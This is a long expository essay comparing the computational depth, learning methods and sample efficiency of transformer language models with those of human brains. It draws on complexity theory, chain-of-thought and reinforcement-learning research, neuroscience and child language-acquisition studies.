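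Deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of if-then rules is almost certainly outside TC⁰. When every rule has one condition, such as "if A, then B", a model can join rules in pairs, as with the swaps. But when rules have two conditions, such as "if A and B, then C", nobody knows a general way to avoid working through them in order. A transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail on some long enough lists, unless TC⁰ contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. Hardly any complexity theorist believes it does, though nobody has proved that it doesn't. Merrill and Sabharwal's list also includes planning a sequence of actions.

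Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Developers chose transformers largely because parallel computation makes training on huge datasets practical. Merrill and Sabharwal also raised the possibility that these limits help learning by leaving fewer solutions to search through, but they had no evidence for it.

The proof doesn't establish how long an input has to be before a model fails, so a large model might handle every list of rules that anyone would give it. The theorem also concerns perfect accuracy, and people make mistakes on long lists too. Most importantly, it doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output.

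### How writing adds depth

A model that writes out a chain of thought makes a new pass for every token, so a conclusion reached in layer 80 can return to layer 1 as part of the next input. In the cup problem, the model could write the new order of the cups after each swap. Each pass would then only have to work out one swap, however long the list was.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds. It depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

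| Tokens written before the answer | What a suitable transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Every problem an ordinary computer can solve efficiently |

A transformer can imitate any computer program if there is no limit on how much it can write, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of these results. In the usual proofs, the model writes down the state of an imaginary computer and carries out its steps one at a time.

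These results show that suitable parameters exist, not that gradient descent will find them. But writing out intermediate steps can also make a method easier to learn. For example, gradient descent struggles to learn the odd-or-even problem with 20 squares directly, but a model that writes "odd" or "even" after each square only has to learn how one more square changes the tally. If its training includes written tallies, gradient descent can correct each step separately.

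Language models are too shallow for some kinds of reasoning when they must answer at once. This objection doesn't apply to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as most leading models now can.

### Counting steps in a model and a brain

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people can recognise a picture in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds a step, the brain has time for only about 100 steps in sequence.

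Suppose a person spends ten minutes on a mathematics problem, and a model with 80 layers, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, writes 10,000 tokens about it. At 200 steps per second, the person's brain has time for 120,000 steps. The model performs 800,000, counting each layer as one step for every token.

A biological neuron may compute more in one step than a simple unit in an artificial network does. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London built a detailed simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output, millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron's branches, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

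| | Model with 80 layers | Brain | Brain, with each neuron as 5 to 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer (one token, or half a second) | 80 | 100 | 500 to 800 |
| Long answer (10,000 tokens, or ten minutes) | 800,000 | 120,000 | 600,000 to 960,000 |

On this rough count, the brain has more depth than the network for quick judgements, and neither has a clear advantage on long problems. But the last column may overstate the brain's depth. A network might need many layers to imitate a dripping tap, and that wouldn't mean the tap was computing anything useful.

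The count also leaves out how much information each step passes on. In Llama 3.1 70B, each layer passes 8,192 numbers to the next for every token, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each. Only the chosen token goes from the last layer back to the first, and choosing one from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits. Later passes can look up the numbers computed for earlier tokens, but each layer's output is available only to the layers above it. The brain has no such bottleneck from one moment of thought to the next. Its connections also change while a person works, whereas a model's parameters usually stay fixed.

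The count also doesn't measure how many of the steps are useful. Many written tokens only complete a phrase, and much of the brain's activity during those ten minutes has nothing to do with mathematics.

### Do models use the layers they have?

If language models reason badly because they have too few layers, they should make full use of the ones they have. In 2025 Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts looked for evidence that models in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families do so.

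A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer changes the list by adding to those numbers. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of a model changed this list much less than those in the first half. Skipping one of the later layers also had much less effect on the computations that followed. They found no evidence that models used more layers for questions that required linking more facts.

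They then trained a simple conversion from the numbers inside a shallow model to those inside a deeper one. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, so the middle of the shallow model corresponded to the middle of the deep one. The deeper model seemed to spread the same work over more layers. If it had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, its last layers should have had no good match in the shallow model.

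This makes 80 layers per token look like an upper limit on useful depth. It also weakens the case that adding layers would deepen reasoning, which Yudkowsky doubted in 2021. But the study examined models that were trained mostly to predict text, where few tokens require a long calculation in a single pass. Models with the same design might use their layers more fully if they were trained on tasks that required long calculations.

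### Running the same layers again

Another way to add depth is to run the same layers several times before choosing each word. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that does this. It has two layers at the start, a block of four that it can repeat, and two at the end. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though the model stores only eight.

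Looping also avoids the 17-bit bottleneck, because the full list of numbers goes back to the start of the block. The model did better on several reasoning tests with more repetitions, especially in mathematics. But later that year Wenquan Lu and colleagues examined it on arithmetic and found only limited evidence that it computed intermediate results in order. Extra repetitions brought small gains, and the model did far worse than models that wrote out their reasoning.

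Much smaller looped networks attracted attention by solving puzzles that large language models had failed to solve. In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million parameters. Its brain-inspired design combines a fast module with a slow one. Wang's team reported that it solved about 40% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of grid puzzles.

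The ARC Prize Foundation tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%. Replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about five points. A loop around the whole network, which fed its proposed answer back in for improvement, mattered much more. The network had also trained on the worked examples from the puzzles used to test it. When trained on those examples alone, it still solved 31% of the public test puzzles, compared with 41% when other puzzles were included. Most of its success therefore came from learning those particular puzzles, not from general skill built up on others.

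Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from later in 2025, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network of about 7 million parameters. It reached about 45% on the same kind of puzzle and solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for the earlier model. But Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues found that most of its accuracy on the grid puzzles came from the first round of its loop. It also failed completely when they replaced the label identifying the puzzle.

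These small networks show that a loop can replace many parameters on a narrow task. But they are little evidence that a loop makes a network general, because each one had to be trained on the kind of puzzle it was tested on.

### Training on whole chains of thought

Pretraining scores each forward pass on how well it predicts the next word of a human text, while reinforcement learning on chains of thought scores a sequence of thousands of passes by its result.

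In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt then gets a score:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Gradient descent then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the attempt's score.

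Training that rewards correct answers will strengthen a habit such as checking a result or going back to try another method if it leads to more correct answers, even though it may make the next word harder to predict. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a pretrained model by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of long reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its chains of thought grew much longer, although nobody had told it to write more.

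But if all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen methods that the model sometimes produces by chance, so researchers dispute whether it adds any new abilities.

### New abilities or old ones made reliable

Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

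1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning raises its chance on the first to 90% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 10% to 45%. With 50 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves just the first.

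Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers also read some of the reasoning on hard problems to check that the original models weren't just guessing. They concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to use methods it already has.

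Aayush Karan and Yilun Du supported that conclusion later in 2025. They came close to the trained models' single-attempt scores without further training, by choosing among the original model's outputs and favouring chains to which that model assigned a high overall probability.

However, researchers at NVIDIA found new abilities when they trained a small model with reinforcement learning for longer and on more varied problems. Their method, ProRL, used more than 2,000 training steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest, and smaller or absent in some areas of mathematics. But the original model had already learned from chains of thought written by a larger reasoning model, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning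 can add to pretraining alone.

In a cleaner test, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented ways to transform a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that required applying two of them in a row. It learned to apply three or more in a row, which its training had never required. Training to imitate correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect. In another controlled experiment, Charlie Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced real gains only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of what the model could already do.

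The two sides also disagree about what counts as a new ability. Suppose training reduces a model's mistakes from 1% of steps to 0.1%, as in Shulman's example. The model then solves 100-step problems much more reliably, but even before training it would almost certainly have solved one at least once in 256 attempts, so Yue's test would show no new ability. On a 2,000-step problem, the chance of success on one attempt rises from about one in 500 million to 14%, and the same test would show a large new ability. Greater reliability on short problems can therefore let a model solve much longer ones.

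*Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, suggests that not all of the improvement has to be in the parameters. It combines reinforcement learning with instructions in the prompt that improve in response to written feedback. The combination needed as little as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning alone did, and its final performance was higher. It also changed the model's behaviour on other tasks less and left it better able to learn the next one. The instructions could hold what was specific to a task, while the parameters kept more general habits.

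### Do new concepts have to enter the weights?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks text in the prompt can't do this for a truly new field. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* and the discussion below it, he argues that a model's understanding has to be in its weights (its parameters).

He imagines training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. A sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which depends on other ideas. The model has to work out all of these ideas from the beginning on each pass, with only a fixed number of layers. Writing notes doesn't help, because on the next pass the model can't understand the notes any better than the textbooks.

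A student in the same position would take weeks, but her brain would change as she studied. Later she would read the same sentence already understanding the earlier concepts. Byrnes says that sending her finished notes back to her past self would save little time.

He accepts that a model with a chain of thought can in principle imitate any computer. But he considers this irrelevant, because a person can follow instructions for a calculation without understanding what it is for. His argument is about whether a model could build on new ideas.

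One commenter replied that a model can feed the results of its later layers back to its earliest ones by writing them down. After working out what a matrix does, a model might write an explanation suited to the way it processes text. Its early layers could quickly turn this into a useful internal representation, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to write such explanations. Byrnes answered that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model with no prior knowledge of linear algebra.

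The answer may depend on how many layers a model needs to recover each concept from a good explanation. If it needs four, and each concept depends on the one before, an 80-layer model could recover 20 concepts in a single pass. That might be enough for linear algebra but not for a field built over a century. Nobody knows the real figure, and Byrnes says nobody has done his experiment. People often use an idea correctly without rebuilding everything beneath it each time, and a model may be able to do the same.

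Byrnes's other evidence is indirect. He notes that companies spend billions of dollars on pretraining data, and that models tend to struggle with large private codebases full of unfamiliar, interconnected parts. Both observations fit his theory, but also the simpler explanation that models do better with more practice. When another commenter objected that models can already do eight-hour programming tasks in unfamiliar code, Byrnes replied that someone who had read billions of lines of code could do those tasks without learning anything new. He may be right, but his reply makes the theory harder to test, because any success could be explained as recombining old knowledge.

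Most current products do have the practical limit he describes. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* compares a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, like Drexler's expert, because nothing in a conversation changes the weights and the model loses all of it when the conversation ends. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that written notes will make up for much of this as models get better at using them, and that the notes will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

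Other researchers are trying to move information from the prompt into the weights. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, presented a network in February 2026 that reads a document and immediately produces a small update to a model's weights. NVIDIA describes a method, TTT-E2E, in which a model keeps training on a long text as it reads. Byrnes said that Sakana's approach fell short of what he means by real continual learning, in which each new idea can support the next without limit. But he expects someone to invent an algorithm for this eventually, and he says his argument doesn't show that language models are unintelligent or can't become superintelligent. His argument is against fixed weights, and it leaves open how far a network could get if gradient descent continued while it was in use.

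### Few stages and constant feedback

The brain combines few stages with a lot of feedback. When a monkey or a person sees an object, signals pass from the eye through a relay station to the visual cortex, then through about four main areas before reaching neurons that respond to whole objects. An image-recognition network may have 50 or more layers for the same task.

But signals in the brain also travel backwards. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen mapped the connections among 32 visual areas in the macaque and found that most connected pairs had connections in both directions. This allows the same neurons to work on a picture repeatedly. Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio pointed out in 2016 that a very deep network whose layers share parameters is equivalent to a shallow network with feedback, run for many steps. Geiping's looped model is closer to the brain in this respect than an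 ordinary transformer.

Feedback seems to matter most for difficult pictures. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last of the main visual areas, while macaques looked at pictures. Some of the pictures were easy for monkeys but hard for the networks of the time. IT took about 30 milliseconds longer to represent the object clearly in those pictures than in the others, long enough for signals to go back and forth.

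The brain also has separate systems for different kinds of learning. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's severe epilepsy removed most of his hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. Yet he got better from day to day at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising.

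According to a widely held theory that James McClelland and colleagues set out in 1995, the hippocampus quickly stores single experiences and later replays them, so that the cortex can learn from them gradually without losing existing knowledge. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues contrast this with language models, which have only slow pretraining and fast use that doesn't change the weights. They note that continuing to train a model tends to damage what it learned before, while human brains update memories during sleep with little interference.

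The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but its main circuit has few stages, and signals pass through it mostly in one direction. It helps to time movements and correct errors in them. In 2014 doctors in China reported the case of a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but she had married and had a child. So many neurons in a shallow circuit can be less important to general reasoning than a smaller number connected by constant feedback.

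None of this shows that a network needs a hippocampus or a cerebellum to be general. A chain of thought can do some of what feedback does in the brain, and a store of notes can do some of what the hippocampus does. The clearest difference is that the brain's systems pass what they learn to one another, while a language model's notes normally don't change its weights.

### Similar activity, different methods

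If networks and brains reached the same results in the same way, their different designs would matter less. Neuroscientists can predict the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) fairly well from the activity of image-recognition networks shown the same pictures. Many took this as a sign that networks and brains work alike.

Muzellec and Kar's *Reverse Predictivity* (2025) tested how well neurons predict the internal features of networks, rather than the other way round. The test used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). The neurons predicted many of the networks' features poorly. Between one monkey's neurons and another's, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

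The networks therefore contain many features that are missing from the monkeys' recorded activity. The features they shared with IT predicted the behavior of animals and people better than the features they didn't share. Part of the mismatch may come from size, because Muzellec and Kar found that the number of features in a network affected the result, and two monkeys are much closer in size to each other than a network is to a monkey. Still, a network could predict a brain's activity well while doing much of its own computation differently.

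Better networks are not necessarily more like brains. In a talk reported by the newsletter 1B2A (2026), Muzellec said that increasing a model's capacity improved its predictions of neurons but worsened predictions of the model from neurons. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found on three tests that networks stopped becoming more like primates, and in some cases became less like them, as their accuracy reached or passed the human level.

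Passive viewing may also make networks and brains look more alike than they are. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with two macaques that either just looked at pictures or had to identify the objects in them. The match was worse during the task, although the researchers had expected it to be closer because the networks were trained to recognise objects.

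In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the most brain-like parts of language models are the parts that perform the task. People completed patterns of icons such as AAABAAA, where the next icon is B, while the researchers recorded their eye movements and electrical brain activity (EEG). Seventeen language models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, completed the same patterns in words or symbols.

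The researchers studied attention heads, the small units in each layer that bring in information from other words. For each head, they checked which patterns it treated as similar and how closely this matched the EEG. They also measured how much each head helped the model answer correctly. A head's match with the EEG was almost unrelated to how much it helped, with an average correlation of 0.017.

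When they then removed the 12.5% of attention heads that contributed most to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell about 43 percentage points more than when they removed the same number at random. For the most brain-like heads, the extra loss peaked at about 13 points, when nearly a quarter of all heads had been removed. Some of the brain-like heads attended to the odd one out in a pattern, such as the B in AAABAAA, much as people's eyes did. Removing these odd-one-out heads reduced accuracy less, on average, than removing random ones.

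So these models took in the patterns somewhat as people did but mostly used other parts to solve them. But the evidence about people is coarse. EEG combines the activity of a great many neurons, and eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, so some heads could look brain-like by chance. The models also had to answer without a chain of thought.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models do share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. It compares their answers rather than their internal activity, and it also switches off attention heads in the models to test what causes the resemblance. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because a model could share people's habits on familiar questions and still solve abstract patterns differently.

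Networks and brains could form similar representations without learning them in the same way. In a study from Meta, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues searched brain activity for signs of the error signals that gradient descent sends back through a network. The order in which those signals arise in a network, and their arrangement across its layers, did not match what the researchers found in the brain. They concluded that networks and brains probably learn in fundamentally different ways, even where their representations are similar.

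## How much experience people and models need to learn something new

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It is the most direct measure of learning ability, because two people can score the same on an exam even if one learned the skill in an afternoon and the other practised for ten years.

### Words heard and tokens read

In the widely cited paper *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that a child surrounded by conversation hears up to a million words a month, and a child who hears little speech about a tenth of that. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year.

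Developers of the most capable models rarely publish the size of their training sets, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. That is about 27 trillion words, at three-quarters of a word per token.

| Person | Words heard or read so far | How many times more Qwen3 trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 4.5 million |
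| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 450,000 |
| Keen reader aged 20 | 400 million | 68,000 |

A child who hears a million words a month would need more than two million years to hear 27 trillion words. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gives 92,000 years for ChatGPT, which at the same rate is about a trillion words. In 2023, Frank put the gap between children's and AI models' data at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025) raised the top of that range to a million.

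### What the word count leaves out

These ratios exaggerate how much more text a model needs than a child does to learn the same things, because models also learn much that a child isn't expected to know, such as contract law and how to restart a web server. Qwen3's training text covered 119 languages and dialects, so much of it probably taught the model things that no one person knows. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained very small models on stories that used only a young child's vocabulary, and the models wrote coherent stories of the same kind. But larger language models had written the training stories, so the small models had unusually good training data.

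Children also get a lot of information that text doesn't contain. Frank suggests that sight, touch and the other senses may help them learn what words refer to, and that conversation may help because adults respond to the child and simplify what they say. Evolution may also have prepared the brain for this learning.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern doubts that the volume of sensory data explains much about how people learn. The eyes send the brain a huge number of bits, but most of them repeat what came a moment before. People who are blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be surprising if the volume of sensory data mattered most. Gwern also doubts that choosing what to explore explains why children learn quickly, since they will happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

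The point about blindness shows that no single sense is essential, but not that text alone is enough, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks to people.

Researchers can also train a network on what a child saw and heard, as *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* discusses. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a network can begin to connect words with objects from a small part of one child's experience, although this is much easier than learning to hold a conversation.

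### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge has addressed the same question since 2023 by limiting teams' training data to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the first winners did better on the challenge's tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens.

One of the main tests contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people scored close to 90%, and the combined judgement of 20 people scored 96%.

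Networks learn most common grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but they do much worse on constructions that are rare in speech to children. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions, and it was hardly better than chance at judging how to form questions. According to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, even the most impressive of these networks could not produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by the age of two.

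The networks also had more practice than the word limits suggest. The early rules let a model go through its training text any number of times, and the current rules allow ten. A model trained on 100 million words can therefore process a billion in total, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

Children's advantage doesn't seem to come simply from the kind of language they hear. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same grammar scores as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Training on simple text first hasn't consistently helped either. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that no entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries, and no entry that used pictures beat the organisers' baseline models.

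This doesn't support the idea that senses or conversation help children learn efficiently. But it is only weak evidence against that idea, because captioned photographs and corrections from a chatbot are poor substitutes for a parent who points at a dog and says "dog". Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models process their input differently.

BabyLM models also have a more basic weakness. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) considered testing the models with instructions or examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from them. They cite earlier research in which a mechanism needed for this skill appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The lower figure is more than four times the number of words Frank's keen reader meets by the age of 20. Frank points out that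 a child who has heard only a few million words can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

Children and networks differ more in learning ability than in grammar. The kind of training data matters as well as the amount. Lake and Baroni's network learned to use new words from a few examples because it was trained on 100,000 small languages that required this skill. Networks seem to learn the skill much more slowly from ordinary text.

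### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts with random parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. On this view, researchers should compare the trillions of words a model trains on with everything that shaped the brain, including the experience of our ancestors.

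The trouble with this reply is that ancestral experience could reach a child's brain only through the genome, apart from what other people teach. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador worked out in 2019 how little fits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. A brain with 100 billion neurons has at least 100 trillion connections. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need

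100 trillion × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, and most of the genome has nothing to do with wiring the brain. Even the smallest Llama 3 model, at 16 bits per parameter, is about 20 times the size of the genome.

Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome can't list every connection in a brain, but it can contain rules for making them. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" works as well for a billion neurons as for a hundred. Rules like this can produce a lot of innate ability, and Zador stressed that many animals rely on it. Spiders, for example, can hunt without being taught.

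Evolution can therefore give a child a good way of learning and some expectations about objects, faces and speech, but not a large store of facts. This may explain why children quickly learn what objects do, but it can't explain their vocabulary or knowledge of chess. A neural network has to get both its knowledge and whatever general methods it ends up with from pretraining.

Some linguists think evolution provided much more of language. In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues argue that a child's grammar grows with very little outside input, because children are born able to consider only certain kinds of rule. They say children can't learn rules based purely on the position of words in a sentence, while language models learn them easily. The genomic bottleneck doesn't refute this, since a restriction on possible grammars might take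 up little space in the genome. The BabyLM results don't settle it either. Bazin and colleagues say that research on networks hasn't yet shown that a learner can acquire a child's grammar without built-in knowledge of language, but that this doesn't prove the knowledge is necessary.

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that this bottleneck makes people better at novel tasks. Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested a related idea on artificial networks in 2024. They trained a small network, which represented the genome, to generate the parameters of a much larger one. Given labels for two connected neurons, the small network produced the strength of their connection. It had far too few parameters to store every strength, so it had to find regularities in the wiring.

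The large networks produced through the compression bottleneck could do almost as well before any training of their own as a fully trained network. They also learned new tasks and datasets better than networks that hadn't gone through the bottleneck, though only on the more complex problems. The researchers suggest that the bottleneck keeps simple circuits that are easy to adapt and discards details that suit only one task.

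This is some experimental support for Ngo and Yudkowsky's point, though the mechanism is slightly different. Ngo was talking about individuals who have to learn everything again, while Shuvaev's networks inherited more adaptable circuits. Neither mechanism explains why people learn so much more than chimpanzees, whose genome is about the same size. Ngo attributed that difference to culture and the small adaptations that support it.

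A video-game experiment shows how much people's learning speed depends on their expectations, whether innate or learned. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple game with ladders, spikes and a key. When the researchers redrew it so that nothing looked familiar, the time people took to finish rose from about two minutes to more than 20. This fits the prediction that people lose much of their advantage when their experience doesn't help. But they were still far faster than a learning algorithm that started with no expectations.

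### Learning from a prompt

A trained model can also learn from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user shows it three product descriptions with a code after each, it can often give the right code for a fourth, although nobody trained it on that coding system. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 brought in-context learning wide attention in 2020.

Part of the mechanism consists of small, simple units called induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "dax" was followed by "red" earlier in the prompt, an induction head makes "red" more likely after the next "dax". Induction heads are the mechanism that Charpentier and colleagues said needs billions of tokens to develop.

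Attention can also do something close to a step of gradient descent, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 for simplified transformers. For example, a prompt might give a total of 6 for two apples and 3 for one apple, then ask for the total for four. A learner that starts with a price of zero and takes one step of size 0.2 down the slope of half the squared error gets

price = 0.2 × (2 × 6 + 1 × 3) = 3

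Its answer is therefore 4 × 3 = 12. An attention layer can get this answer without working out a price. It multiplies the new quantity by each earlier quantity, then uses the results to weight the earlier totals:

answer = 0.2 × (4 × 2 × 6 + 4 × 1 × 3) = 12

The model calculates the price directly from the receipts without changing its parameters, so what it has learned lasts only while the receipts are in its input.

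A few examples in the prompt can greatly improve a model's performance. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a test of sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", in which a model has to match each verb to the right noun. Several models, including versions of GPT-2, did worse than chance. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that people in such experiments, unlike the models, had received instructions. When he put two examples in the prompt, a model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people. Two examples are too few to learn English grammar from, so they probably showed the model which of its existing abilities to use.

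Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, is a better test of new learning. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a 500-page grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. Google reported that the model then translated Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Later that year, Seth Aycock and colleagues studied how models do this and found that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated examples and very little from its explanations of the grammar.

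Models can therefore learn quite a lot from a long prompt, but in this case they seem to have relied on similar examples more than on rules. Lappin concludes that language models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks.

Learning from a prompt can be more flexible than learning in training. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. In further experiments, models trained on invented statements of the form "A is B" usually couldn't answer when asked who B was. Models have no such difficulty when the statement is in the prompt. A person who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can use the fact in both directions and still remember it next week. A model can use the fact in both directions while it is in the prompt,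 but can retain it only through training.

### Making new learning last

The obvious remedy is to keep training a model on the material it is given in use, but this takes a surprising amount of text. In 2024, Zitong Yang and colleagues wanted to teach a Llama 3 model the contents of 265 articles and stories, about 1.3 million tokens. They had another model write 455 million tokens of new text about them, 350 times as much as the originals. Training on this new text raised the Llama model's score on questions about the articles and stories from about 39% to 56%.

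In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write its own study notes. After training on its notes about a passage, the model answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

This kind of forgetting happens because new learning changes parameters that old knowledge depends on. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta built a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. After it learned the new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a design in which different parts of the network change at different speeds,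 somewhat as the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly.

In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a way to make what a model learns from its prompt last. They gave one copy of a model some demonstrations in its prompt and trained a second copy to respond the same way without seeing them. The model learned several skills one after another this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

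These methods make continual learning look more like an engineering problem than something deep learning can't do. But the tests involved collections of facts or a handful of skills. They don't show that a model could keep building on what it learned over a year in a new job, which is closer to what Byrnes means by continual learning.

### Gwern's conjecture about brains

Gwern proposes that people learn from so little because their brains are enormous relative to the data they get. An adult brain has at least 100 trillion connections, which is about 250,000 for every word that Frank's keen reader has met. The smallest Llama 3 model, by contrast, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens for every parameter. Gwern thinks that so much data per parameter tends to make a model rely on memorised details and shortcuts that lower its error quickly but don't generalise well.

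The second part of the proposal concerns the learning rate, which is the size of the steps in gradient descent. A memorised answer often depends on precise parameter values, so a large step destroys it, while a general rule may still work after many small changes. Gwern suggests training a very large network with alternating periods of large and small steps. The large steps would knock it out of one solution after another, and the small ones would let it improve each solution it reached. Eventually it would arrive at a general rule, as small networks do in grokking. The network's large size matters because it should leave more gradual paths from one solution to the next.

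A network of this kind would forget most of its training text and do badly on tests for a long time, a period Gwern compares to childhood. The proposal might also explain sleep, which may shrink connections much as weight decay shrinks parameters, and why some people with extraordinary memories struggle with abstract ideas.

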